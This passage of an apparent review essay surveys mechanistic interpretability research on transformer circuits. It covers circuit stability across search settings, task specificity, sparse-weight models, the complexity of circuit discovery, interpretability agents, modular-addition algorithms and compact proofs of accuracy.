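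They also found that a common way of scoring circuits hides such differences. Suppose a circuit includes the edge from A to C but not the edge from A to B. Edge-level scoring lets A's normal output reach only C. Source-level scoring lets it reach both, because A is the source of at least one edge in the circuit. Connections that the search rejected then contribute to the circuit's score. For the core common to all five conditions, source-level scoring raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest. Scoring whole heads can therefore make an incomplete list of edges look almost perfect.

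This is a good argument against treating a difference in edges as a difference in mechanism. It is weaker against *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, because ACDC's circuits for the copying task were not forced to differ and overlapped far more than 4%. The copying task also has a simple and well-known solution. Bayat Makou and colleagues say their results are consistent with the model having several independent routes to the answer but don't show that it does. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results but did not include the tests that swapped internal states.

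### Would two analysts report the same circuit?

Stability matters most when someone has to rely on the explanation. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) imagines two analysts preparing the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Both study the same model with the same software but choose different settings, each with a precedent in published work.

Mahale searched for circuits in GPT-2 small, again using the task with Mary and John, and varied seven choices, including the search method, the replacement values, the metric and the prompts. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the chosen threshold. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about whether the behaviour depended mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or widely distributed.

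Two randomly chosen combinations of the seven choices led to different statements about the behaviour 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) was that the behaviour was widely distributed and mainly in the early layers. The second most common (28.5%) was that it was sparse and mainly in the late layers. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%. The choice of metric had the most influence, but requiring everyone to use the same metric reduced the disagreement only to 59.4%.

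Most of this disagreement comes from size. About a third of the circuits had 10 edges, and more than a quarter had 10,000. Even if a 10-edge circuit lay entirely inside a 10,000-edge one, their overlap would be 0.1%. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the statements differed in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random circuits of the same sizes, so the searches do find something about the model. But even when the statements mentioned only the layers, 27.1% of equal-sized pairs disagreed, which is a lot for statements that are supposed to describe the same system.

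Mahale also responds to the argument that different circuits express one mechanism. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of sentences, almost exactly what we would expect if their mistakes were unrelated. (Two circuits that are each right 90% of the time and make unrelated mistakes will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of sentences.) Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond that level on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.015.

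This shows that we can't swap one circuit for another and expect the same mistakes, but not that the mechanisms differ. The smallest circuits were right only about half the time, so a lot of their output was guesswork. The larger ones could contain the same mechanism and still make different mistakes, because each search left out different helpful parts. The results also cover only one task and one small model.

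### Keeping only the stable parts

If a circuit changes when we change a few prompts, one response is to keep only the parts that stay the same. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) run an existing circuit search many times, each time on a random selection of the examples. They include a part in the circuit if more than a chosen share of the runs, τ, include it, and leave it out if more than that share exclude it. If neither happens, the method makes no decision about the part.

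They prove, with a chosen level of statistical confidence, that these decisions won't change if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r examples, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

and p is the chance of dropping each example from a run. With τ = 0.9 and p = 0.5, r is 0, so there is no guarantee. With p = 0.9, r is 4. A useful guarantee therefore requires a search method that still works with only a small fraction of the examples.

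Dropping unstable parts can also improve the circuit. The method left a neuron that responded to birds out of an image classifier's circuit for crocodiles. In the best cases, certified circuits were 56% more accurate than ordinary ones on unfamiliar kinds of image, and certified circuits in GPT-2 small had 80% fewer edges with the same or better accuracy.

However, the guarantee covers only changes to the examples. In Mahale's study, changing the metric had a large effect on the final statements, while drawing a different sample of prompts had almost none. A certified circuit also need not be unique. In the made-up XOR network, a search that always tested n₃ and n₄ for removal first would return n₁ and n₂ every time, and Anani and colleagues' method would certify that pair without indicating that n₃ and n₄ also form a circuit.

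### Do the same parts recur across inputs and tasks?

Each circuit so far has summarised many inputs. Li and Subramani instead found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task. They used five models and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the task with Mary and John, multiple-choice questions about colours, and two sets of school science questions. For each example, they kept the highest-scoring 10% of parts. They then defined the task's circuit as all the parts kept for at least half of the examples.

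They measured consistency as reuse, the average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. They measured specificity by ablating circuits on a separate set of questions:

specificity gap = accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by ablating the other five tasks' circuits

A gap near zero means that removing another task's circuit does just as much harm.

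| Measure | Search method | Heads and MLP blocks | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap (percentage points) | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 29.4 |
| Specificity gap (percentage points) | Relevance patching | 5.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks are therefore consistent but barely specific, while neuron circuits are specific but not consistent. Addition was a partial exception, because ablating the heads and blocks that belonged only to its circuit removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% of its accuracy on the other tasks. The task with Mary and John was an exception to the pattern for neuron circuits, because ablating its neuron circuit didn't reduce accuracy at all.

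The large parts are not specific to one task, because the tasks mostly use the same ones. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 parts: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of those heads sent most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, which suggests a general role. Circuits found with EAP-IG for two different tasks overlapped by 56% on average. For the same task, the circuits found with EAP-IG and with relevance patching overlapped by only 23%, so the method affected the result more than the task did.

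Earlier researchers had sometimes taken shared heads as a sign that two tasks use the same algorithm. Li and Subramani's results suggest instead that the model needs some parts for nearly every task. They also suggest that a model may generalise well partly because it reuses general-purpose parts, which would be worth studying in their own right.

The low reuse of neurons may also exaggerate how much the model's method changes between examples. In the smallest graph, 10% of the neurons is about 23,000, while Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 to reproduce a model's choice of verb. A 10% cutoff therefore includes thousands of neurons that hardly matter, and these could easily change from one example to the next. Li and Subramani also tried smaller circuits and still found much less reuse of neurons than of heads and blocks, but even their smallest circuit contained over 2,000 neurons.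 Some neurons should change anyway, because a neuron that represents "John" isn't needed in a sentence about Lisa and Katie, even if the model follows the same steps as in a sentence about John.

Using the features learned by sparse autoencoders (SAEs) didn't solve this problem in Gemma 2 2B, the one model tested. Circuits of SAE features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

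### How many neurons does it take to change an answer?

In one demonstration in Cammarata's essay, removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B makes it answer a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". Removing 18 random neurons has little effect. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asks how many of the neurons in such a group are necessary. Yavuz used smaller models and different neurons. A group of 12 has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all.

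Yavuz used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with the ones they had when the model was given only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model prefer the first step's answer in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing the activations of random neurons never did.

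The full group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that worked had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This happened more often when the model had been less sure of its original answer, although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing the data.

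Separate subsets like these don't have to be separate mechanisms. If 12 neurons each lower the right answer's lead by 0.5 and the lead is 2, any five of them will reverse it, so the 12 can supply two separate groups of five. If the lead is 4, reversing it takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine must overlap, even though each neuron does the same thing as before. Yavuz found that the real effects added up in roughly this way, so many of the alternative subsets may be different portions of one sum.

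The groups carried over well to rephrased questions but had much less effect on other questions, which is some evidence of specificity. An earlier experiment shows that such evidence can easily mislead. In a model with 0.6 billion parameters, setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27% on questions about capital cities, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with values from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect, so the neurons were supplying a nearly constant signal that the model needed rather than information about particular capitals. Yavuz therefore recommends testing groups with values from other questions as well as comparing them with random neurons.

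### Which claims about "the" circuit survive?

Finding a second circuit doesn't refute the first. The 26 heads are still enough to choose between Mary and John, to a stated accuracy and with stated replacement values, even if other subgraphs can do it too. A second circuit also doesn't refute claims about what a part does in the full model, if researchers tested them there. For example, Wang and colleagues observed the name movers attending to "Mary" in the intact model.

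Claims about roles seem more reliable than claims about exact edges. In the largest model Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, all 25 heads with the attention pattern typical of induction were in the core shared by all conditions. But about 90% of the edges found for only one condition appeared in just one of three searches. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running a search at least three times and keeping the edges found in most runs.

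The phrase "the circuit" is misleading when it implies that the model has no other way to do the task, or that two different graphs must be two mechanisms. The claim that a circuit is specific to its task also needs separate evidence. For circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks, this means showing that ablating the circuit hurts performance on its task more than ablating circuits for unrelated tasks does.

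## Why are small circuits easier to study than a whole network?

When Olah and colleagues proposed studying circuits in 2020, researchers in interpretability did not agree on what to study or how to tell a good result from a bad one. Some wanted benchmarks for comparing methods, and others wanted to test whether explanations helped the people who used them. Olah and colleagues suggested treating a network as a biologist treats an organism, by making claims about it that an experiment could prove false. Their argument for starting with circuits has three premises:

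1. It is very hard to make claims about a whole network that hold up, or even to say precisely what the interesting claims would be.
2. A tiny subgraph avoids this problem. Anyone who understands it should be able to predict what happens when someone edits its weights, and if it is small enough, the question becomes one of mathematics.
3. The price is that claims about a circuit cover much less than claims about the whole model's behaviour.

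They also hoped that researchers could eventually break down claims about a model into claims about its circuits. Small circuits could be easier to study even if this never happens.

### Claims about a whole network

A claim about a whole network can be hard even to state, as the debate about texture shows. Around 2020, many people believed that image classifiers recognise only textures. Olah and colleagues pointed out that people had no clear way to describe the difference between an object detector and a detector for a texture that nearly always appears with the object. The two detectors would behave much the same on ordinary photographs.

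Other claims about whole networks, such as a benchmark score, are easy to state and check but hard to interpret. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested Chinchilla language models on exam questions with four options. The model with 7 billion parameters scored 26% when it had to give the letter of the right answer, close to the 25% expected from guessing. It scored 32% when graded on the text of the answer instead. It also did no better than guessing on a test that only required finding the letter next to a given word, so its low exam score was partly due to trouble with letters rather than lack of knowledge.

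The premise seems right for claims that go beyond the test, such as claims about what a model has learned or how it will behave on unfamiliar inputs. It is too broad if it covers every statement about a whole network.

### Training a network to have small circuits

The clearest evidence that small circuits are easy to check comes from networks that researchers designed to contain them. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code, and after every training update they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept from all of the weights to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

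They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and searched for a circuit for each task by learning which nodes to switch off. Each node was a single neuron, a single number inside an attention head, or a single place where a part reads from or writes to the residual stream. Each edge was a single nonzero weight. They fixed the switched-off nodes at their average values over the training data and looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15 on the task, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86% (e^−0.15 ≈ 0.86).

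These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary ("dense") model that predicted Python code equally well. When Gao and colleagues deleted a circuit's few nodes and left the rest of the network running, performance on the task fell sharply, so the model depended on those nodes.

### Closing a string

Python programmers can put text between single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark has to match the opening one. The circuit that chooses the closing mark has just 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in two steps:

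- At the opening mark, two neurons in the first MLP block produce a "quote detector", which is positive for both kinds of mark, and a "quote type", which is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
- At the end of the string, an attention head uses the quote detector as its key, so it attends to the opening mark. It uses the quote type as its value, so it passes on which kind of mark to write.

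Because the circuit has so few parts, we can easily predict what an edit should do, and if the prediction fails, our explanation of the circuit is wrong. For example, if we reversed the sign of the weight that feeds the quote type into the head's value, the model should close double-quoted strings with a single quotation mark and single-quoted strings with a double one.

The two neurons and the parts of the head that they feed also have few connections that could be overlooked. They have 41 edges connecting them to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit, and a researcher could inspect them all. The curve detectors in InceptionV1, by contrast, have many small connections that nobody has explained.

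### Counting brackets

Gao and colleagues drew a less obvious prediction from a circuit that closes lists. The model has to write one closing bracket after a flat list and two after a nested list. One attention head detects opening brackets, but it attends equally to all the text so far, so its output is an average, not a count. If the average is above a threshold, a later head makes the model write two closing brackets.

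This should cause mistakes. Suppose the detector is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 at every other token, and the threshold is 0.07. (These numbers are made up.)

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Model writes | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | One | One |
| Short nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two | Two |
| Long nested list | 2 | 50 | 0.04 | One | Two |
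| Flat list after a comment containing a bracket | 2 | 24 | 0.08 | Two | One |

The real model made both kinds of mistake. The failure on long lists also occurred in the full, unpruned model, and it closely followed the falling average inside the network. Someone who measured only accuracy might have found that failure by testing long lists, but would have had no reason to connect it with brackets in comments. This strongly supports the idea that people can test an explanation of a small circuit and learn something new about the model from it.

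### What sparse training costs

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and studied them by hand, spending roughly one researcher-day on each. Even among these, some could be traced further than others. The six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the simple explanation have another 1,217. The researchers doubted that anyone could trace this circuit without already knowing which inputs to look at.

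Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run, and the researchers think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best models. For a model of a given total size, removing more weights gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions. But the researchers still had difficulty keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

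One way around this is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at each layer. In one test, Gao and colleagues changed the quote type in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues present both results as preliminary.

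More seriously, a small circuit may not be what the model uses. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reports experiments that mostly reproduced the smaller circuits but also found one for a nonsense task. The task was to complete a sentence with "is" if it named a man and "when" if it named a woman. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, although there was no reason for the model to have learned such a rule. By comparison, the circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" had about 10 nodes.

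Another experiment used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". If the two people always have different genders, a circuit can predict the pronoun by matching Leo's gender or by taking the opposite of Mia's. Of 100 searches, 77 found a circuit that did well on sentences where the genders differed. Many of these circuits failed completely when both people had the same gender, though the full model still gave the right answer an average probability of 81%.

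The post's experiments replaced deleted nodes with zeros. According to the post, using averages instead, as Gao and colleagues did, would probably have given larger but more faithful circuits. Even so, the experiments show that a readable circuit may not describe the original model. The bracket explanation has stronger support because its prediction held in the full model.

### Checking a circuit and finding one

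Once someone has proposed a circuit, testing it takes only a few runs of the model per input. Finding a circuit is much harder. Even if we knew that a circuit in GPT-2 small had exactly nine of the model's roughly 32,500 edges, there would be about 10³⁵ sets of edges to try.

Practical methods avoid trying every possible circuit, but *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* criticizes earlier ones for relying on either inefficient searches or inaccurate approximations. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether a better algorithm could avoid this choice. They studied multilayer perceptrons, with neurons as the nodes.

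Given a network, an input and a size limit, the basic problem is to find a circuit within the limit that gives the same output as the full network when all the other neurons are removed. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete. That means a proposed answer is quick to check, but no known method always finds one in a reasonable time as networks grow. A fast method would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast solution.

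Using a network with few layers or asking for a small circuit doesn't remove the difficulty. Nor does settling for a circuit that is guaranteed to be nearly as small as the smallest one. The researchers obtained these results for several kinds of search:

| What we want to find | Result for known inputs |
|---|---|
| A circuit within a size limit that reproduces the output | NP-complete |
| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete |
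| A small set of neurons that we can patch to get a chosen output | NP-complete |
| A small set that overlaps every circuit able to reproduce the output | At least as hard |
| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs but not another | Feasible |
| A circuit that works, and one neuron in it that we can't remove | Feasible |
| A circuit of any size from which we can't remove any group of neurons | Unknown |

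We can feasibly search for a type of working circuit that Adolfi and colleagues call quasi-minimal. One way to find one is to remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. This takes at most one run per neuron, but the circuit may still contain hundreds of neurons that we could have removed.

Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC, which also removes parts one at a time, is well suited to finding circuits of this kind. They think this helps explain why published circuits often contain unnecessary parts.

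They also show that if a circuit has to match the network on every possible input, finding it belongs to a class of problems thought to be even harder, and checking a proposed circuit can be difficult too. A network with 100 inputs that are each on or off has about 10³⁰ possible inputs. Olah and colleagues' claim that circuits can be studied rigorously holds for experiments on chosen inputs, and for proofs when the circuit is small enough. A circuit that is small compared with its network may still be too large for a proof to be practical.

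These worst-case results show that no efficient method works for every network, unless NP-complete problems can be solved efficiently. Trained networks might still have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility, although they think the evidence so far points against it. They also note that some of the NP-complete searches can be translated into a standard logic problem for which good software exists.

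### When circuits are large

The argument from 2020 is about tiny subgraphs, but a behaviour may not have a tiny one. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how language models learn a rule from examples in a prompt. Their prompts list sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "bar" after complaints and "foo" after compliments, and end with a new sentence to label. The mechanism they found in Qwen3-4B is fairly easy to describe:

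- About 20 heads in the middle layers record at each label what kind of sentence came before it.
- About 90 "reader" heads in the upper layers look for labels whose sentences were of the same kind as the new one, and copy those labels.
- A signal that some label has appeared more than once makes the readers more likely to look at the labels at all.
- Two dozen "brake" heads push against the most recent label, which the readers would otherwise favour.

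This circuit is hard to study piece by piece because it has so many heads. Gao and Gao scored the model by its margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. Removing any one reader lowered the margin by at most 0.09, but removing 20 readers together lowered it by 0.74. Removing 20 random heads from the same layers barely changed the margin. No head in the model directly added more than 0.2, so a margin of 1.3 needs contributions from at least seven heads (1.3 ÷ 0.2 = 6.5).

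Limited strength doesn't fully explain why there are so many reader heads. When the researchers removed 17 of the 20 and quadrupled the strength of the remaining three, they recovered about half of the lost margin when the labels were rare words, but only about an eighth when the labels were symbols. The removed heads must have been supplying something that the other three lacked.

A set of 79 heads preserved about 60% of the margin. The final set had 189 of the model's 1,152 heads (16%) and did better than the full model, partly because some of the heads it left out reduce the margin. These counts still miss part of the computation, because Gao and Gao replaced other heads' outputs only at the end of the prompt. The IOI circuit has a similar share of GPT-2 small's heads (18%), but only 26 heads in total.

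The size of the circuit didn't prevent Gao and Gao from making predictions that could fail. They proposed a formula for how much attention a reader pays to the matching labels:

attention to matching labels = m·s / (m·s + u + c)

Here m is the number of matching labels, u is the number of other labels, s is how heavily the head weights a matching label, and c is the combined weight of everything else in the prompt. If s = 3 and c = 12, a prompt with six labels of each kind gives 18 / (18 + 6 + 12) = 50%, and one with nine of each gives 27 / (27 + 9 + 12) = 56%.

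After fitting the formula to prompts with 12 examples, the researchers used it to predict attention in prompts with 18 examples. They had decided in advance that the median error should be below 0.07, but it was 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in a Llama model. Each head seems to have a roughly fixed amount of attention for matching labels, so extra labels only divide it further. One head gave matching labels 18% of its attention in total when there were six of them and 19% when there were nine.

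Gao and Gao tested a large circuit rigorously without explaining every head separately. They compared groups of heads with random groups, and the directions those heads read and wrote with random directions. Each step is easier to follow in a small circuit, but we can also test a claim about a large group if it is precise enough.

### Multiple choice in a large model

Lieberum and colleagues had already tested whether circuit analysis works on large models. They used the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, which can do the multiple-choice task, and studied how it gets from the correct answer to the matching letter. They did not study how it finds the correct answer.

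Forty-five of the model's 5,200 heads and MLP blocks accounted for 80% of the total direct push towards the right letter. Patching in the outputs of all 45 from a second question usually made the model give that question's answer. But these 45 components cover only the last stage of the computation. The heads that pick the letter rely on information that a large set of earlier MLP blocks writes at the letters' positions, and Lieberum and colleagues did not work out in detail what those blocks do. They also counted each MLP block as a single node, although it contains thousands of neurons.

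The researchers found the parts more easily than they could explain them. For the heads that choose the letter, they could reduce the queries and keys to three dimensions each with no loss of performance on ordinary questions. They guessed that these dimensions represent "the Nth item in a list", a feature that would work with any labels. As they expected, changing the punctuation between the answers made little difference. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the three dimensions accounted for only a third to a half of the heads' effect. When they used the numbers 1 to 4, the model did poorly and these heads hardly contributed. So the guess was partly right, but the heads also seem to use something specific to A, B, C and D.

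### The same task with two heads

The size of a circuit also depends on how the network was trained. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny models only on a simplified version of the task with Mary and John. The input contains two names and then repeats one, and the model has to supply the other. A model with one layer, two attention heads and no MLP blocks got every answer right, while a model with only one head gave each name a probability of about 50%.

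Roughly, one of the two heads raises the scores of both names, and the other raises the right name's score and lowers the wrong one's. If each change is 1 point, the right name's score rises by 1 + 1 = 2 and the wrong one's by 1 − 1 = 0.

Adhikari suggests that circuits in general-purpose models may be more complicated than the task requires because those models also have to do many other things. That is plausible, but the tasks also differ. The tiny model's task has only six names and 60 possible sequences, all of which were in its training data. GPT-2 small has to find the names in sentences of varying length and wording. We therefore can't tell how many of the 26 heads in its circuit are there because of other tasks and how many are there because real sentences are harder.

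Researchers can make a circuit easy to study by choosing what to train, as with the two-head model, or how to train, as Gao and colleagues did. In both cases, they clearly explain a different network from the ones people use.

### Can AI agents do the work?

Spending a day on each circuit is manageable for three circuits but not for thousands. AI agents could do much of this work, and they already write descriptions of individual neurons in bulk. But even an agent a million times faster than a person could not search through 10³⁵ subsets. Agents could help most by working out what a circuit's parts do after another method has found them.

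In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues tested this on six published circuits. They gave the parts of each circuit to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1, which could patch activations, inspect attention patterns and write new prompts to test its ideas. It used an average of 14 tool calls per part, so a circuit of 64 heads would take about 900. Another language model then judged whether the agent's explanations matched the published ones. The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than the same model given a fixed set of results and a single chance to interpret them.

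Haklay and colleagues concluded that matching published explanations is a poor test, partly because those explanations can be wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small model, as attending to the previous token. On 150 ordinary passages, the head attended most to that token only 42% of the time.

The agent may also already know the answers. When the researchers asked Claude directly, it listed the heads in the IOI circuit and their roles without running an experiment. It didn't mention recognising the task while working on it, and its explanations still contained mistakes, so memorisation would have been easy to miss. To test whether it used the evidence at all, they mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones. Its explanations became much worse once more than 70% of the mixture was shuffled, so it wasn't working from memory alone.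 The test doesn't show how much memory helped when less of the mixture was shuffled.

Much stronger models have appeared since Claude Opus 4.1, so we can learn little from its scores about what agents can do now. Memorisation has probably become a bigger problem, because newer models can be trained on more of the published research.

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't require a published explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They used these swaps to score how well an agent had sorted heads into groups, from −1 to 1. On five of the tasks, the published groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, the agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18.

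This test checks whether heads belong together but not whether the agent has correctly described what they do. An agent that remembered the published groups would also score well. A more demanding test, suggested by the bracket circuit, is to have the agent predict how the full model will behave on a new kind of input or after a particular edit, and then run the experiment. An explanation too vague to make a prediction would fail, and using a newly trained network would ensure that the agent could not have read the answer anywhere.

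## Can a whole network be explained part by part?

Olah and colleagues hoped that claims about a whole network could be broken down into claims about its circuits. That would require an explanation that covers every part of the network and holds for every input. Researchers have come close for a few tiny networks trained on arithmetic, but not for any language model, even one with a single layer.

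### Adding numbers modulo 113

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock numbered 0 to 112. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7, because 120 is 7 more than a full turn. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. After training on 30% of them, the network got nearly all the others right.

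It does this by placing each number on several circles. On a circle with frequency k, each step from one number to the next is k/113 of a full turn. The network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If we write w for 2πk/113, the calculation for each circle has three steps:

1. The embedding turns the first number, a, into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for the second number, b.
2. The attention heads and the MLP block combine these into the cosine and sine of w(a + b). The rule for the cosine is cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and there is a similar one for the sine.
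3. The output weights give each possible answer, c, a score of cos(w(a + b − c)).

The network then adds up the scores from the five circles. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 after any whole number of turns. For 100 + 20 and the right answer, a + b − c is 113, which is a whole number of turns on every circle. If the five circles count equally, the scores for 7 and two wrong answers are:

| Frequency | Score for 7 | Score for 8 | Score for 15 |
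|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

With frequency 14 alone, the network could hardly tell 7 from 15, which scores 0.998 before rounding. The other circles separate them.

Several checks support this account. A sum of five such cosines explains 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from those scores greatly increases the loss, while removing everything except the five reduces it by 70%. Nanda and colleagues also used the account to study training. The network first memorised its training examples, and its accuracy on other inputs rose suddenly only after about 10,000 passes through the data. But when they measured its performance using only the five frequencies, they found that it had started improving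 thousands of passes earlier, so the sudden rise in accuracy came from a gradual change in the network.

Simple formulas that each use a single frequency fit 433 of the 512 neurons well, but *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues never explained how the MLP block computes the values the algorithm needs. They showed that the block outputs the right cosines and sines, and treated the block as a black box.

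### Did similar networks learn a different algorithm?

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this algorithm the Clock and reported that a small change to the network leads to a different algorithm. They trained transformers to add modulo 59, including some with constant attention, which always gave the two numbers equal weight. These networks seemed to use a method they called the Pizza.

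To add 10 and 3 on a 12-hour clock, the Clock algorithm adds their angles. The sum, 300° + 90° = 390°, is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock. The Pizza algorithm instead takes the point halfway between 10 and 3, which is inside the circle. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 lie on the same line through the centre, at 15°, so the network can get the answer by identifying that line.

The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, but their sums differ. Networks compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are not opposite on another. In one network, accuracy was 33% with a single circle and 91% with three. When Zhong and colleagues isolated each of these circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the output scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

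Later work disputes that there are two algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argued that both kinds of network use the same general method. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then examined one network of each kind from Zhong and colleagues' published collection. They grouped neurons by frequency and found that, in both networks, more than 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs lay in a flat disc, as the Pizza algorithm predicts. They concluded that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

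This is fairly strong evidence that the two networks are more alike than they first seemed. But in Zhong and colleagues' tests, the distance between the two numbers strongly affected the Pizza network's score for the right answer, and affected the Clock network's score much less. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how different two calculations must be to count as separate algorithms. Researchers still disagree about this even though they can test every input to the network.

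### Using an explanation to prove accuracy

You can test how much an explanation leaves out by trying to prove something with it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set out to prove that a model's accuracy over all its inputs is at least some value. Running the model on every input would prove this without any understanding of how the model works, but it takes a lot of computation. They asked whether understanding the parts would give a shorter proof.

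They trained 151 models, each from a different random starting point, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model had one attention head and no MLP block. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average, and all worked in much the same way. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies whatever it attends to. If the numbers are 20, 19, 5 and 3, it gives about 77% of its attention to 20 and nearly all the rest to 19, so 20 gets the highest score.

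There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The first shortcut works because a head's output is a weighted average. Suppose the input is 12, 40, 5, 7. Roughly speaking, if the model picks 40 whenever the other numbers are 12s and a final 7, and whenever they are 5s and a final 7, it must also pick 40 when 12 and 5 appear together. So the proof only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers. Shorter proofs also use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number being attended to.

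| What the proof uses | Approximate number of arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how the model works | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The separate roles of attention, copying and the direct path from input to output | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The pattern in the attention as well | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third is shorter still, but its guarantee is much weaker, even though the models are the same.

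The guarantee weakens because a proof has to assume the worst about anything it doesn't explain, whereas an ordinary ablation fills in typical values. Suppose the right answer leads by 2 points, and ten unexplained parts each raise or lower that lead by 0.3. If the signs of these effects are unrelated, the total effect is typically about 0.3 × √10 ≈ 0.9, so the model is nearly always right. But if all ten lowered the lead, it would fall by 3 and the model would be wrong. To rule this out, we would need to know why that never happens, and there may be no short explanation.

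Errors grow even faster when the calculation multiplies several matrices together. Gross and colleagues replaced each of the matrices that determine attention with a simpler version, introducing only a small error each time. But the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. The method used to bound the error also matters a lot. When they simplified the direct path, a careful method guaranteed an average accuracy of 63%, while a cruder one guaranteed 0.0003%.

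A weak guarantee can therefore mean that the explanation is wrong or that the proof handles errors wastefully. The quality of the explanation does seem to matter, since among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be higher for models whose attention was closer to the simple pattern. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) describes a similar test on 100 networks trained to combine rearrangements of five objects. One explanation gave a guarantee of nearly 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the rest. Many of the networks with a 0% guarantee turned out to depart from the explanation. An older explanation gave no useful guarantee for any of the 100.

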